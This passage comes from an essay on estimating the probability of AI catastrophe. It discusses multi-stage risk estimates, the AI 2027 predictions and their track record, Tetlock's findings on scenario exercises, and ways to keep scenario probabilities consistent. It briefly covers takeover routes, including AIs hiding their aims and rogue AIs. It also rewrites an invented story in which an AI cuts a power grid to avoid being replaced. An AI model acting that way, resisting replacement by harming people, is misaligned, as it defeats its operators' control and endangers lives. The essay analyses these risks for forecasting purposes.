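The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Harms, who does alignment research at MIRI, wrote a long reply that quotes the five stages. Each is a way for humanity to avoid disaster after the ones above it have failed:

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it works | Chance of catastrophe still remaining |
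|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find other methods that make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the dangerous AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The blogger added that people can make the opposite error by forgetting to multiply. In Silver's case, passing the first stages made the rest very likely, but the blogger did not think a failure of ordinary training would make all the later safeguards hopeless.

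Harms agreed that staged reasoning is sometimes useful but thought the estimate had all three faults. A person can say "given that the earlier stages failed" without really imagining such a world. If ordinary training had failed to make AIs safe, that would suggest that the problem is difficult, that other methods are less likely to work and that the AIs may be good at hiding their aims. Suppose this lowered the last three safeguards' chances of working from 70%, 60% and 20% to 50%, 40% and 10%. Together, these fairly modest changes would almost triple the chance of catastrophe, from 2.6% to 7.3%.

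Bentham's Bulldog had justified some caution by taking "the outside view on each step", which means relying on general experience rather than the details of the case. Harms replied with a calculation that uses the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next 100 years. Someone with no special knowledge of 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is sensible, and choose the same figure for every other year. The chance of surviving all 100 years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. That result is correct if the risk really is 1% every year, but it is a mistake to choose 99% because it sounds moderate, without checking what the hundred figures imply together.

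Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, one rogue AI might do enormous harm even if most were safe, or humans might gradually lose their influence as AIs outcompeted them. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at 8%. If that does not overlap with the 2.6% estimate, the two add up to about 11%, so a reader who remembers only the 2.6% will badly underestimate the danger the blogger saw.

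The first stage raises a different problem because it includes the possibility of a global ban, while the book's title is about what happens if somebody does build superintelligence. For that claim, the figure is 2.6% divided by 0.9, or 2.9%. The correction is small here, but it would be large for someone who thought a ban likely, because they could give catastrophe a low probability and still agree with the title.

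### How the early steps of AI 2027 turned out

The disputes over Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog concern steps that nobody can check yet, but the first steps in *AI 2027* can be checked because they had dates in 2025 and 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. By July, a preliminary analysis of further data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

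| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was more like 0 to 2 months |
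| By late 2025, an AI is "great at helping with AI research" | AIs helped a lot with coding and less with other research |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and some of their successes were easy. They admitted that one passage, about how companies train AIs to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. But *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent check of 53 predictions, also found that most of the capabilities arrived late. It found a different pattern for events in safety, security and government.

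FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives examples. FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed a more sceptical forecast to *AI 2027* and had thought the story far-fetched, but a year later they found many of its parallels with reality unnerving. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. As in the story, the company did not release the model to the public.

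Other matches are looser. In the story, the Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading AI company in late 2026, and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions in 2027. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, and in February 2026 the Defense Secretary declared the whole company a risk to the supply chain, but a judge blocked that decision. A generous reader could count these events as two predictions that came true early, while a strict one could object that the government and its favoured company grow closer in the story. FutureSearch accepts that it is hard to measure how much of a story has come true.

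China, which has a large part in the story, had done little that FutureSearch could see.

By the autumn of 2026 the evidence on speed had changed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the evaluation group METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this guess was very uncertain. The public report omits the evidence that faster growth in computing power cannot explain the change.

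Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded on 10 November that AI was speeding up overall AI progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress to 1.9 times its normal rate by the end of 2026, but algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, so a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is the larger effect.

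Marcus doubted that AI agents would really be advancing AI research by the end of 2025, and these results suggest he was mostly right about the date. But he also argued that such a delay would push back everything after it. Less than a year later, the part of the story that depends most on those agents was ahead of schedule. Progress can speed up after a late start, so the timing of the later steps depended less on the earlier ones than he assumed.

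### What an early success says about the later steps

The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts several times as evidence arrived. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), posted in August, made little further change. In November, all of the latest update's authors forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

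Their method shows how to update on an early step. They used a computer model to generate many possible futures, kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when the new kind of AI arrived. The median date was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been about 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later, because the speed-up in the remaining futures had grown more slowly than in most of those they had first kept. This is the same operation as working out the chance of the fifth step in the table of hard and easy worlds.

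A weakness of the filter is that the few futures that survive it come from a model that may be wrong. Before METR's report, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, and a result that surprising casts some doubt on the model. They looked for faults in it without reaching firm conclusions, and they compared its answer with those from simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

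Readers without a computer model can ask how strongly an early success favours the view behind the story over its rivals. Suppose that someone gives a 20% chance to the view that AI will greatly speed up its own development. If that view is right, they expect evidence like METR's with a probability of 50%, and otherwise with a probability of 10%. After seeing the evidence, they should give the view 56%:

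(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.56

Suppose also that a later step, such as an AI that outperforms all human researchers, has a 90% chance of happening by some date if the view is right and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability of that step rises from 26% to 54% because the reader now thinks the view is more likely to be right, even though they have learned nothing directly about the step. If the reader distrusts METR's estimate because of the missing evidence, the 10% should be higher and the change smaller.

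A correct prediction should barely change our confidence in a scenario if everyone expected it or if rival views predicted it equally well, as with a company's rising revenue in a booming industry. Soares argued to Carlsmith that if events fit the first few stages that somebody named in advance, whatever led that person to name them was probably "onto something", and the later stages deserve more trust. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, adds some support for this. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says that reality was closer to it than even he had expected, though he had never been confident of every detail.

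In April 2026, before METR's estimate, FutureSearch applied this reasoning cautiously. Its forecaster thought the parallels made later parts of *AI 2027* more likely, but moved the expected arrival of superhuman programmers only from 2032 to 2031. China's absence led the forecaster to lower the probability that China would have a major role.

A reader therefore needs to update the probability of each step in *AI 2027* separately. Faster research raises the chance of superhuman AI in 2027. It may also raise the chance of losing control, because it leaves people less time to make AI safe. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would want, or about whether a hostile AI would keep some humans alive.

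## How can scenarios be written and judged without distorting probability?

The usual remedy for a single persuasive story is to write several, but this can make people's probability estimates worse, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Researchers have tested some of the other remedies, with modest results, and the rest are sensible but untested.

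### Several scenarios instead of one

Consultants who run scenario exercises claim that imagining a wider range of futures makes their clients less overconfident. Tetlock tried this with political experts, using the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different futures added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158% (Econlib, 2006).

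During the exercise, the experts moved from a general break-up to more and more specific stories. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. Tetlock thought the vivid images and plausible plots made it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so they became less accurate as well as less consistent.

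LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, reports that the effect was larger for experts judging their own field than for people judging subjects outside theirs. It was also larger for "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views, than for "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but those judging their own speciality made the worst errors in the exercise. Hedgehogs were protected by their habit of dismissing odd possibilities. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found the same habit in judgments of the past, where experts committed to a general theory of history were more likely to deny that events had nearly gone another way.

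LeCompte also reports that the effect grew with the amount of detail, and that it was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stay the same. Stories of AI catastrophe are usually detailed and always about change, and many of their keenest readers are specialists. Such readers may therefore be especially prone to the error, though Tetlock did not test them. (LeCompte describes the evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy as limited.)

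When Tetlock pointed out the faulty totals, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. Keeping those proportions can preserve the distortion. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together. After the exercise, the expert still says 70% but gives the various kinds of break-up a combined 88%. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the probability of a break-up has risen from 30% to 56% even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

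Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that ten or a hundred stories of AI catastrophe might convince readers better than one. Tetlock's results suggest that a hundred stories could lead readers to overestimate the probability of catastrophe, especially if nearly all of them end the same way.

Scenario exercises can work better if people also learn to avoid these errors. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training. Scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but also warned them not to predict too much change or let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several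 estimates.

The table gives average Brier scores for forecasters who worked alone in the first year. These scores run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, forecasters did better with scenario training than with no training, and better still with probability training. The gains were small, and since the scenario course taught several things at once, we can't tell whether the warning about totals helped. The questions also stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could often look up similar events, which they couldn't do for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

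Other studies measured confidence or decisions instead of accuracy. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops for American transport agencies planning 30 years ahead. Experts said whether the agency should make each of several investments, such as a highway or a port, and how confident they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, after spending the morning on one scenario, and after hearing about all of them.

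Experts who studied a single scenario tended to change their opinions to suit it, although they were supposed to be advising on the next 30 years in general. In one workshop, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable when the investment was useful in the expert's scenario, compared with 31% when it was wasteful.

Seeing all the scenarios changed most of the experts' judgments, but their average confidence barely changed (81.1% to 81.4%). In a separate workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%. This shift toward flexibility may be the best reason to read several scenarios, because a plan that works in many futures depends less on knowing which one is likely. But the workshops had no control group, and nobody yet knows which investments will turn out well.

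Phadnis and colleagues found only two earlier experiments on how scenarios affect confidence, and their results conflict. In one, business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In the other, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of matters such as Chicago's murder rate.

Some guides to scenario planning advise choosing scenarios with roughly equal probabilities, so that readers don't give an unlikely one too much weight. People who write about AI often can't follow this advice, because the scenario they most want to discuss may be one they think is unlikely. If they publish three stories of the same length with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 89%, they should print each story's probability beside it.

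### Listing the alternatives too

A reader who has just studied several routes to a catastrophe could also list ways it might not happen. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues review experiments in which giving reasons against a favoured hypothesis affected people's confidence more than giving reasons for it. They suggest that people rarely consider opposing reasons unless someone prompts them.

Planning a search for a missing person offers a closer test. Planners mark out a search area, then estimate the probability that the person is in each part of it or outside it. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, showed 32 experienced searchers a map and told them about a fictional deer hunter lost in Nova Scotia. Everyone first estimated the chance that he had left the search area. Half then judged five ways he could have left, while the other half judged five parts of the area where he could still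 be. Everyone then estimated again the chance that he had left.

The planners who considered the ways out raised their average estimate of the probability that he had left, from 19% to 22%. Those who considered the parts of the search area lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The changes were small, and only 11 of the 32 planners became more confident in the possibility they had examined. Eight of those 11 were among the more experienced half, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

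The planners' estimates for the separate possibilities were much further off. They had just given the hunter a 19% chance of leaving, but their estimates for the five ways out added up to 72% on average, and those for the five parts of the search area added up to 107%. Their final figure for leaving was only 22%, so they didn't just add up their estimates. It therefore seems safer to list the routes and then judge the outcome as a whole than to give each route a number and trust the sum.

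The hunter was fictional, so the study cannot show whether 22% or 19% was the better estimate. Hill had a practical reason to prefer the higher figure. Searches most often fail because the person has left the area and planners are slow to look elsewhere. But planners can also give up on an area too soon, because searchers often walk past someone without finding them. Hill suggested that half of a planning team should list ways the person could have left the area while the other half lists places they could be within it, but did not test this.

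A group discussing AI could divide the work in the same way. Half would list routes to catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen or a gradual loss of control. The other half would list ways it might be avoided, such as progress stalling, ordinary training making AIs safe, or people catching a dangerous AI early. The two lists should be about equally long and detailed, since support theory predicts that a longer list for one side will raise that side's judged probability. But weak or odd examples can lower an estimate, so equal length does not guarantee a fair comparison.

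### Estimating the outcome before reading

Readers can write down the probability of an outcome before they read a scenario that leads to it. Afterwards, they can estimate the probability of the scenario's path and estimate the probability of the outcome again. If they rate the path as more likely than the outcome, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

Suppose a reader thinks an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, then reads a story about one and gives its specific path a 3% chance. If the original 2% left out this path, the estimate for catastrophe should rise to 5%. If the 2% already included it and the reader has learned only that the story was well told, the 3% should come down.

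Averaging two inconsistent estimates would hide the inconsistency without showing which estimate was wrong. Automated forecasting has the same problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that simply forcing related estimates to be consistent can make a good estimate worse by adjusting it to fit a bad one, and proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning behind each.

None of these studies tested the whole procedure. Asking the same person about both events reduces contradictions but does not eliminate them, as in the experiment with words in a novel. An explicit check would catch the remaining contradictions, but it would not catch a reader who overestimates the probability of both the path and the outcome.

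Writing down an early estimate could also make readers reluctant to revise it. In one of the transport workshops, a single scenario changed only 36% of the judgments that experts had held with the highest confidence, compared with about 70% of the rest. Part of that gap may be because people who are already certain can't become more so. Still, readers should treat their first number as a record to compare with later ones rather than a position to defend.

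Counting may also help, since people break the conjunction rule less often when they estimate how many people fit a description. A reader could imagine 1,000 possible futures, estimate how many contain an AI catastrophe, and then estimate how many of those also match the scenario. The second number can't exceed the first. But the original result is about groups of people, and nobody can sample possible futures, so this too is advice rather than a research finding.

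### Asking a language model

People who ask a language model to judge a scenario should apply the same checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models gave consistent probabilities to nested outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* calls contradictions "the rule rather than the exception" when a model answers each question separately. For example, a model may give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. In direct English-language tests of the conjunction rule, *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, but violation rates of 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. A good score on a well-known problem may not carry over to a new one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that the model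 Jev chose correctly in all 500 answers to one conjunction problem, then incorrectly in all 500 answers to an edited version. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar measured the inconsistency of forecasts about stock returns by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. Adding irrelevant details could increase that profit tenfold. It therefore makes sense to ask a model about the outcome and the path together, and to repeat the question without the story's irrelevant details.

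### Marking the details that matter

Writers can tell readers which details their argument depends on and which only illustrate it. Recent AI scenarios come with some of this explanation, but it is often outside the story, so people who read only the story will miss it. Yudkowsky and Soares explained their choices on a website, AI in Context in a separate document, and Lifland on a podcast.

Where a story could go more than one way, the writer can give each branch a probability. *AI 2027*, for example, splits when a committee votes on whether to slow down. Suppose the writer of a similar story gives a slowdown a 30% chance, and catastrophe a 5% chance after a slowdown and a 30% chance without one. The total is then 22.5%:

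0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.225

This is the law of total probability, which *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses to test whether a language model's answer depends on how someone divides the question. A writer can use it the same way. If the branches give 22.5% but the writer's direct estimate is 10%, one of the figures needs to change. Each branch also needs an early sign that readers could observe within a year or two if events were heading that way.

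The writer should state the total probability first, because printing small probabilities could make readers underestimate the total, as it did in the experiments with fleas and vitamins. None of the studies described here tested whether labels and branch probabilities improve readers' estimates of a long scenario's probability.

### A scenario rewritten

Here is a short invented story of the usual kind:

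> In 2031 an AI called Larkspur runs the American power grid. It discovers that its operators plan to replace it, and it cuts the supply. Engineers cannot restore power in time, and more than a million people die.

The motive is probably the most persuasive detail, because it supplies a plausible cause. The writer can keep it as an example while making a much broader claim (all the figures are invented):

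> There is a 2% chance that, by the end of 2035, an AI acting against its operators' wishes will kill more than a million people. Half of that risk comes from AIs that run essential services, and half from all other routes. For the essential services, three things have to happen. People hand a service over to AIs with little supervision (50%). One of these AIs then works against its operators, and nobody notices in time (20%, if people have handed over a service). The damage kills more than a million people (10%, if both of the earlier things have happened). For example, an AI might cut off the American power grid in 2031 to stop its operators from replacing it, but the forecast could come true with a different service, country, year or motive. Three other results are more likely. People may never hand over a service in this way (50%), they may do so without any AI working against them unnoticed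 (40%), or an AI may work against them unnoticed but kill fewer people (9%).

The probabilities of the three steps multiply to 1%, and the three more likely results account for the other 99%. Estimating a separate 1% for other routes keeps the writer from treating the route through essential services as the only way to reach the outcome.

The next table adds the original story's details one at a time. The last column counts how many of 20,000 imagined futures would match.

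| Version of the claim | Probability | Futures out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI acting against its operators' wishes kills more than a million people by the end of 2035 | 2% | 400 |
| … while running an essential service | 1% | 200 |
| … and the service is a power grid | 0.4% | 80 |
| … in the United States | 0.1% | 20 |
| … in 2031 | 0.01% | 2 |
| … to stop its operators from replacing it | 0.005% | 1 |

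The original story is 400 times less likely than the outcome it illustrates, even if we treat "Larkspur" as a label and not as part of the forecast. A critic can now see how many of the 400 futures each objection would rule out. Proof that no AI will ever run the American grid would rule out 20, while proof that people will always supervise AIs closely in essential services would rule out 200.

The new version is longer and duller, and its numbers are no more reliable than the judgment behind them. A writer who wants the danger to feel real could publish the Larkspur story unchanged, with the table above it so that readers see the 2% figure first.
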